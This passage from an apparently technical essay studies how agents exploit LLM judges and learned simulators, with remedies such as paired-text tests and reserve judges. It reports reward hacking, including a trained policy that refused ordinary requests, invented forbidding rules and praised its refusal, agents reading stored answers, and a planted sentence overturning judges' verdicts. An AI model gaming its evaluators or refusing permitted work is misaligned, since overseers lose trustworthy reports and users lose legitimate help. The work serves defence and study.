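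This is a stronger form of the early objection to Arthur and Hugh, and Turner named approval-directed agents among the designs to abandon, except those that choose from a very small set of actions. He objected to agents whose goal is a high grade. He did not object to an agent that thinks of a few plans and picks the one it likes best, or to grading an agent's behaviour during training. He wanted developers to instil the real goal instead, so that an agent would avoid errors in its own evaluation of plans rather than seek them out.

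Rohin Shah objected that the alternative has a matching weakness, because developers may instil a slightly wrong goal. If they reward an agent for diamonds but sometimes mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one, they may get an agent that wants pictures of diamonds and pursues them just as hard. He added that a grader only has to be good enough that the particular actor it grades can't find its errors. Shah thought it unclear which approach would work better in practice.

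Charles Foster answered that aiming an actor at a grader requires two successes, a grader that can't be fooled and an actor that cares about the grader's output, whereas instilling a goal requires only one. Even when everything goes to plan, an actor aimed at a grader still wants to manipulate it. Shah wasn't persuaded that the number of required successes determines which approach is better, because two small errors can do less damage than one large one.

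Wei Dai objected that a careful grader in the thought experiment would spend 4,999 of the 5,000 years improving its own defences before reading a dangerous plan, and would then refuse to answer if it still felt unsafe. Turner replied that any procedure that wasn't perfectly robust would be hacked. Dai also pointed out that people talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies even though they consider only a few ideas at a time, so agents with goals of their own aren't safe from misleading plans. Another commenter thought that searching for high-scoring plans might be too useful to give up, in which case somebody has to make it safe.

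For the database migration, Turner seems right, at least, that an agent that can consult a copy of the judge while drafting will find persuasive plans far faster than one that is only trying to move the records. It can try thousands of drafts in private and submit one, so the real n in the model is much larger than the number of plans the overseer sees. That is a good reason not to give the agent the judge or its scores while it plans.

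But changing what the agent wants wouldn't remove the problem, because the overseer itself picks the plan with the highest score, and fifty plans from a sincere agent still differ in how convincing they sound. The exploitation in the mathematics experiment didn't depend on an agent aiming at high scores, since the reward alone made the worthless answers spread. Shah's objection also applies, because an agent that has learned from past migrations to care about matching record counts would sincerely propose the script that ruins the customers' names. Turner's argument is a reason to distrust very high scores from an agent that aims at them, but it doesn't show how the overseer could do without a judge.

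### A controller that stopped the fireballs

The classic case of an agent exploiting a simulator comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained a world model on 10,000 recordings of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, where the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. They then trained a tiny controller entirely inside the world model, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

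In early trials, the controller found movements that kept the simulated monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. To make the world model's flaws harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber raised its temperature, which made its predictions more random.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
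|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller nearly always got a perfect score in simulation, but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the simulation. Higher temperatures added so much randomness that the simulated game was too hard to learn from.

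At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn and wasn't quite exploiting the simulation. An overseer would see the same near-perfect but meaningless simulated result whether the controller had exploited the simulation or had nothing to learn. The remedy resembles the varied simulated customer in *LOGIGEN*.

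### Recent simulators and recent judges

Even much better simulators have this problem, and the best evidence comes from comparing fixed policies with trained ones. *WoVR+* (2026) compares a learned simulator with a real robot, using two policies on each of three tasks. Before any training in the simulator, success rates in the simulator and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97. That is only six data points, but a developer could reasonably conclude from them that the simulator was ready for use.

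*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows why that conclusion can fail. Singh trained walking policies inside learned simulators, then tested them in a physics model of the robot. Every simulator Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. Making a simulator more accurate didn't reliably help. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator, and all of them predicted the robot's movements better than the original up to eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced policies that failed. The study tested only one robot on flat ground, in a physics model Singh built by hand, and some of the failures may not have been caused by exploitation.

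The theory is discouraging too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. It proves that, for large enough sets of policies, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all the same. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. However, the proof shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists, not that an agent will find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur. MONA's limit on the planning horizon is appealing for a similar reason.

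Robotics researchers have tried to give simulation errors less time to build up. *WoVR* (2026) starts its simulated rollouts near the decisive moments of a task, such as contact with an object, because a rollout that starts from the beginning may have drifted into a false success by then. For the migration, an overseer could start a rollout from a real test copy taken just before the website switches over. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) instead retrains the simulator on what each updated policy does, so that its training data keeps covering the situations that policy tends to reach.

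The kind of failures the simulator learns from also matters. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that one robot simulator gave successful and failing actions almost the same value, with a gap of 0.002. Retraining on ordinary failed attempts widened the gap only to 0.014. Retraining on demonstrations altered partway through so that they failed widened it to 0.124, although the two sets of failures also differed in other ways.

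Judges also become less reliable when an agent is optimized for their scores. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model that judged robot tasks from images gave an agent increasing reward, although the agent never completed the task. The debaters in the last section learned to exploit their judge with invented quotations. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a program rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score but did not train the agent. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain technical terms, and the rewritten instructions had the agent put those terms in a standard preamble to every explanation.

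The most worrying experiment is by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and used the strong model to evaluate the results. When the smaller judge scored without reasoning first, its scores for the policy rose towards the maximum of 9, while the strong model's scores eventually fell.

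When the small judge reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, but the researchers read the answers and found that one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. The strong judge kept giving these answers high scores even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1 was also fooled, and on a creative-writing benchmark that it judged, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. As Turner's argument would predict, a weak model had found a way to fool much stronger judges, although nobody had designed it to seek high scores.

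### Fewer candidates, several judges, early stopping and a judge in reserve

The easiest remedy is to consider fewer candidate plans, and its effect on the expected value depends on the tail of the sway distribution. If sway is normally distributed with s = 1, going from 100 plans to 10 lowers the expected sway from 1.77 to 1.09, but also lowers the expected value by the same amount. If sway is rare but enormous, going from 1,000 plans to 100 nearly doubles the expected value. Since an overseer rarely knows which case applies, and a bad migration is far worse than a slightly slower one, a handful of plans seems a sensible limit. The count has to include revisions after a rejection and any drafts the agent scored privately.

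A second option is to use several judges and subtract a penalty when they disagree. This helps against wording that fools only some of them. Suppose each judge's sway has variance 4, as with s = 2. If 3 of those 4 units are specific to each judge, averaging four judges raises the expected value of the highest-scoring of 100 plans from 1.12 to 1.51. If only 1 unit is specific to each judge, the expected value rises only to 1.22. A penalty can't do much about the shared part, because judges that are all fooled by "All checks passed" don't disagree.

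The size of the penalty is also hard to set. The simulator that Singh audited makes five predictions at once, and a companion method lowers the reward when they disagree. Predictions with more disagreement tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But the true outcome fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. An overseer could use disagreement to decide which plans a person should review first, but it shouldn't treat agreement as a measure of how wrong the judges could be.

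Stopping training early can work if quality rises before it falls. In experiments by Liu and colleagues that used judges that didn't reason, quality peaked higher and fell later when the judge was larger. A softer limit is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the original one, but this didn't prevent the policy from exploiting the judge in those experiments. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can't be relied on when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, because a policy can earn an enormous average score by very occasionally giving an answer that scores extremely high, which barely increases the divergence.

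The difficulty with early stopping is knowing when to stop. Lyu and colleagues could predict roughly when exploitation would begin, since it took a few hundred undeserved rewards, but they had planted the flaws themselves and so knew which ones to watch. Without such knowledge, a developer needs a second measure of quality that isn't used to train the agent.

That measure could come from a judge kept out of training. It would have caught the policies whose score from the strong judge fell, but missed the ones that learned to refuse. The strong judge's scores for those policies kept rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps, when they seem to have learned to refuse. This may be partly because the small judges had learned from the strong judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained small judges to reason without those examples, the policies no longer fooled the strong judge, and its scores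 revealed the problem. A reserve judge should therefore have as little as possible in common with the judge used in training. Even that isn't a guarantee, since the refusals also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

A judge also stops being held out once developers use it to make choices. If they keep the version of the agent that it scores highest, they are selecting for its errors too. The same problem arises when they tune a judge on a small set of examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a judge that agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases used to adjust it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

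For the migration, the best check to hold in reserve is probably a direct test of the data rather than another reader. The overseer can choose a plan using the judge, then run it on a test copy and compare the customers' names with the originals. The wording of the status report can't affect that comparison. If the names don't match, the overseer should find out why before trying the runner-up, because working down the list until a plan passes would make the comparison another score that plans are selected for.

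## Testing whether a judge is being swayed

A judge can agree closely with people and still be easy to sway. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a judge of computer-use agents agreed with human annotators 97% of the time. Of 480 attempts the judge passed, the annotators also called 475 full successes. But the judge and the annotators saw the attempts unaltered, so these figures don't show whether more reassuring text would have changed the judge's verdicts. Testing that requires changing only the text and having the judge decide again.

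### The paired-text test

*Gaming the Judge* used this kind of comparison to measure the effect of invented progress. The developers of an overseer can run it on their own judge in five steps:

1. Collect rollouts of actions with a known real result. Past migrations are a good source, because the developers can simulate them again from the state the servers were in beforehand.
2. Write two versions of the agent's text in each rollout, one plain and one confident, without changing any fact.
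3. Give the judge each version separately and in random order, with no memory of the other version.
4. Count the verdicts that flip to acceptance and the verdicts that flip to rejection.
5. Repeat the test with each restriction on what the judge may read.

The recorded results need checking first. Dong, Ma and colleagues audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Some agents had succeeded in a way the scoring program didn't recognize, and some tasks were impossible. Recorded successes may be more reliable. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a manual audit of one of these benchmarks found no false successes but more than thirty false failures.

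People should also check the two versions of the text, because a model asked to sound confident may add a false claim, such as that somebody compared the customers' names. The test would then measure the effect of that claim as well as of the tone. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded the safety policy that a judge applies, and accepted a rewording only if three people agreed that it preserved the meaning in six respects. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, provide free software for generating and reviewing tests like these. When they had a model edit agents' transcripts to introduce violations, a reviewer had to correct 14 of the 16 edited transcripts.

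### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A judge reads 400 failed migrations twice, once with plain text from the agent and once with confident text.

| | Passed with confident text | Rejected with confident text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed with plain text | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Rejected with plain text | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Total | 92 | 308 | 400 |

The false acceptance rate is 40/400 = 10% with plain text and 92/400 = 23% with confident text. The confident version flips 60 verdicts to acceptance and 8 to rejection. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares these two numbers:

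(60 − 8)² / (60 + 8) = 2,704 / 68 ≈ 39.8

The other 332 pairs got the same verdict twice and don't affect the result. If tone made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, with about 34 expected each way. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It would reach 39.8 less than once in a billion tests, so the confident text almost certainly changed the judge's verdicts.

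The effect is a rise of 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 17. The statistic doesn't measure the size of the effect, and even a trivial effect would be statistically significant in a big enough sample.

Some verdicts would flip even if the text stayed the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two judges repeat identical comparisons ten times and found flip rates of 2.9% to 7.6% per item. Random flips should go equally in both directions, so they don't bias McNemar's test, but they do inflate the total number of flips. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the flip rate on identical reruns. One of their judges, GPT-5.4-mini, changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when they reworded the policy and 6.8% when they reworded nothing, so most of those changes probably weren't caused by the rewording. In the migration example, a rerun rate of 4% would account for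 about 16 flips, eight in each direction, which would include all the flips to rejection.

Some of the failures may also have been recorded wrongly. At the rate that Dong and colleagues found, 61 of the 400 would not be real failures, and the judge could conceivably be right about all 40 that it passed with plain text. That would change the false acceptance rates but wouldn't explain the flips, because both versions of a migration have the same true result.

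*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that counting every judge's vote as a separate observation makes a result look more certain than it is. Ten judges reading these 400 pairs still provide only 400 observations, or fewer if many of the attempts are nearly identical.

### Repeating the test with restrictions

A restriction can pass the paired-text test trivially if it removes all the text that differs between the two versions. The judge then reads the same thing twice, and its verdict flips only at random. The overseer wants this result, but the restriction may also have removed useful information. The developers should therefore also measure how many successful migrations the judge still accepts under each restriction.

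They should test the whole overseer as well as the judge. If a summarizer fills in fields for the judge, both versions have to go through the summarizer, because confident wording could change what it writes in a field. Some of the varied text should also go into the script before the simulation starts. The simulated agent may react to it, as the frozen loan officer reacted to the tone of a summary, and a test that only edits finished rollouts would miss that reaction.

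A judge that rejects everything would never be swayed, so the test also needs changes that should alter the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared verdicts on 493 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair was written to satisfy a scoring rule and the other to break it. The verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of pairs. In 39.6% it stayed the same, and in the rest it moved the wrong way. For the migration, the developers could add a line to the rollout showing a damaged name, leave the cheerful status report unchanged, and check that the judge now rejects the script.

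### Changing a fact that should not matter

Another test changes a fact that is irrelevant to the decision, such as which engineer asked for the migration. The nationality swap in the loan task worked this way, as did the statements about consequences in *Context Over Content*.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the method. A model lists factors that might influence a decision, then writes versions of each case with and without each factor, and McNemar's test is used to check whether the decisions shift. On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence said they belonged to a minority religion. Testing many factors will produce some false alarms, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the significance threshold by the number of factors. With twenty factors, a 5% threshold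 becomes 0.25%.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code and query databases. They falsely told each judge, in one sentence of its instructions, that an expert had reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, this overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In one database migration, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but still failed the attempt because of that sentence.

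An expert's opinion is evidence, so some deference is reasonable, but it is harder to defend once the judge has checked the rows itself. In 67% to 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then overrode it to agree with the note. The sentence had about half as much effect when it appeared among the agent's own messages, where an agent's text would normally be.

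Brown and colleagues also tested remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful flips from 18% to 5%. But the note had also led the judge to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts, and with the warning this fell to 12%. The warning's author knew what kind of manipulation to expect, so the warning would probably work less well against an unfamiliar kind.

### Comparing rollouts with no rollouts, and with reality

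Sway can also be revealed by comparing the judge's verdicts on past migrations with and without a rollout, as the Augur study did for product decisions. If the judge shifts towards acceptance after seeing the rollouts as often for failed migrations as for successful ones, the agent's text may be swaying it. A world model that predicts success too often would have the same effect, so repeating the comparison without the agent's claims can help separate the two causes.

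When an action goes ahead, the developers can compare the simulated result with the real one. If the simulated names were intact and the real ones are full of question marks, the world model was wrong, and a more sceptical judge might not have helped. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvo*, make a similar distinction for customer-service agents. If a simulated customer never raises one of the real customer's key requests, they blame the simulation and leave that conversation out of the agent's score. This is sensible when looking for faults in the agent, but developers estimating how often the overseer is wrong should keep such cases in, because nobody will know in advance which simulations are faulty.

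Only approved actions get a real outcome, so the comparison misses good plans that the judge wrongly rejected. Running a random sample of rejected scripts on a test copy would provide the missing data.

### Scores that rise while real results do not

If an agent trains against the judge, or the overseer picks the highest-scoring of several plans, the developers also need to check results using a measure hidden from both the agent and the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy, measured with a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, so the gap is larger than one would normally expect.

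The arithmetic shows where to look for such a gap. If a is the share of answers that are correct, f the false acceptance rate and r the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

acceptance rate − a = (1 − a)f − ar.

The gap can't be larger than 1 − a, where a is the share of plans that are good. If 90% of migration plans are good, even a judge that accepts everything overstates success by only ten points. Developers should therefore track difficult migrations separately, or the easy ones will hide how much the judge overstates success on the difficult ones.

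The same gap can appear without training. When Zhou had a judge choose its favourite of 16 programs, the judge's acceptance rate was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With a single program, the gap was 20 points. Choosing from 16 raised the share that passed only from 27% to 29%. An overseer that picks among several plans could run this check in an afternoon.

A model's accuracy can stay flat during training because of the model rather than the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against several frozen judges. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. Wang then repeated the training, rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's acceptance. The larger model improved by 5.4 points, so the judges had probably been holding it back.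 The smaller model showed no clear improvement even then, so its flat accuracy under a judge is weak evidence against the judge.

The agent also mustn't be able to find the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that could read stored results from earlier evaluations. Their runs scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

### Published figures on judge reliability

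Published agreement rates vary widely. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,302 attempts on which no model judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed were failures. The paper's own judge passes between 1% and 8% of failures, compared with at least 22% for one older system and at least 45% for another. Those systems normally run on older models, which may explain part of the difference. In a step similar to the paired-text test, the new judge scores each attempt with and without the screenshots to expose claims that the screenshots don't support.

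A judge's agreement rate means little without the rate at which people agree with each other. On one set of comparisons in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the best judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.920 for people. Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a judge that assessed whether agents had overstepped their instructions gave the same answer as the annotators on 67 of the 68 cases where all five annotators agreed. Eight of its nine false alarms were in cases where the annotators disagreed with each other.

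Judges use their scales differently, so each judge and task needs its own pass mark. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) does this for judges that look for cheating, choosing the score at which each one wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. An overseer could instead choose the score at which the judge passes 5% of known failures. But a pass mark set on plain text won't be reliable for confident text, as the jump from 10% to 23% in the migration example shows.

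Weng and colleagues propose publishing a "Judge Card" with each judge, listing the judge's sensitivity to wording, its response to changes that should matter, and how often its verdicts flip on clear cases. They also combine these measures into one score, which seems less useful. GPT-5.6-sol scored only 0.54 out of 1, although rewording the policy caused no more flips than rerunning the judge with the same wording.

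### What the tests miss

An agent that trains against a judge can explore many more variations than a paired-text test, which includes only those that people or a model wrote for it. Zhou's training produced 255 wrong answers that were newly accepted by all three judges, which came from different model families. For 117 of them, none of the judges had accepted the earlier answer. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly set out, so a test of confident language would not have included answers like them. Wang's strongest judge accepted a wrong answer in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

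A better test would attach the trained agent's own status reports to older failed migrations, after removing any facts that don't fit. Even this test would cover only the tricks the agent has found so far.

Reading the judge's explanations is a poor substitute for counting flips, because an explanation can leave out what swayed the judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as written in 1950 and another as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, this shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the "newer" answer, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Two other judges mentioned the dates in about half their explanations and were swayed just as much. The judges only had to give a brief reason, so leaving out the dates doesn't prove that they were concealing anything.

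Using a second model to determine the true results is also unsafe, because it may share the judge's weaknesses, as the strong judge used by Liu and colleagues did. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy three judges at once, the share of wrong answers accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Agreement within a panel can mislead for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation ρ between their errors. For k judges, the formula is

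k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

### When to distrust a verdict

Some warning signs are visible in a single verdict, and others only in the overseer's records.

| Sign | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| The verdict changes when somebody rewrites the agent's text in flat language | Hold the action and decide from direct checks |
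| The verdict changes when the judge reads the same rollout again | Treat the case as undecided and pass it to a person |
| The judge's reasoning points to one verdict and its answer gives another | Set the verdict aside and check the evidence in the reasoning |
| The only support for a key fact is something the agent wrote, including a message its script prints | Check that fact on the real system or a test copy |
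| The judge passes more plans than before, but real results haven't improved | Stop training against this judge and return to an earlier version of the agent |
| The judge, the agent or the world model has changed since the last test | Repeat the tests before relying on new verdicts |

The operator should not keep asking until the judge approves, because repeated readings, like repeated drafts, give a bad plan more chances to pass.

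If no direct check is available, the operator can have a new judge write down a forecast before it reads the rollout. Zhou found that in mathematics, a judge told to work out the answer for itself still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and it slightly worsened a very small judge's results on programming tasks. For the migration, the judge would have to use the script and the facts about both servers, including the text setting, to predict what happens to accented letters.

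If there is no test copy, the company can run the migration but keep the old database until it has compared the real records. If that isn't possible, the operator should refuse the script, whatever score the judge gave it. Once the company knows the true result, it should add the rollout to the collection for the next paired-text test.
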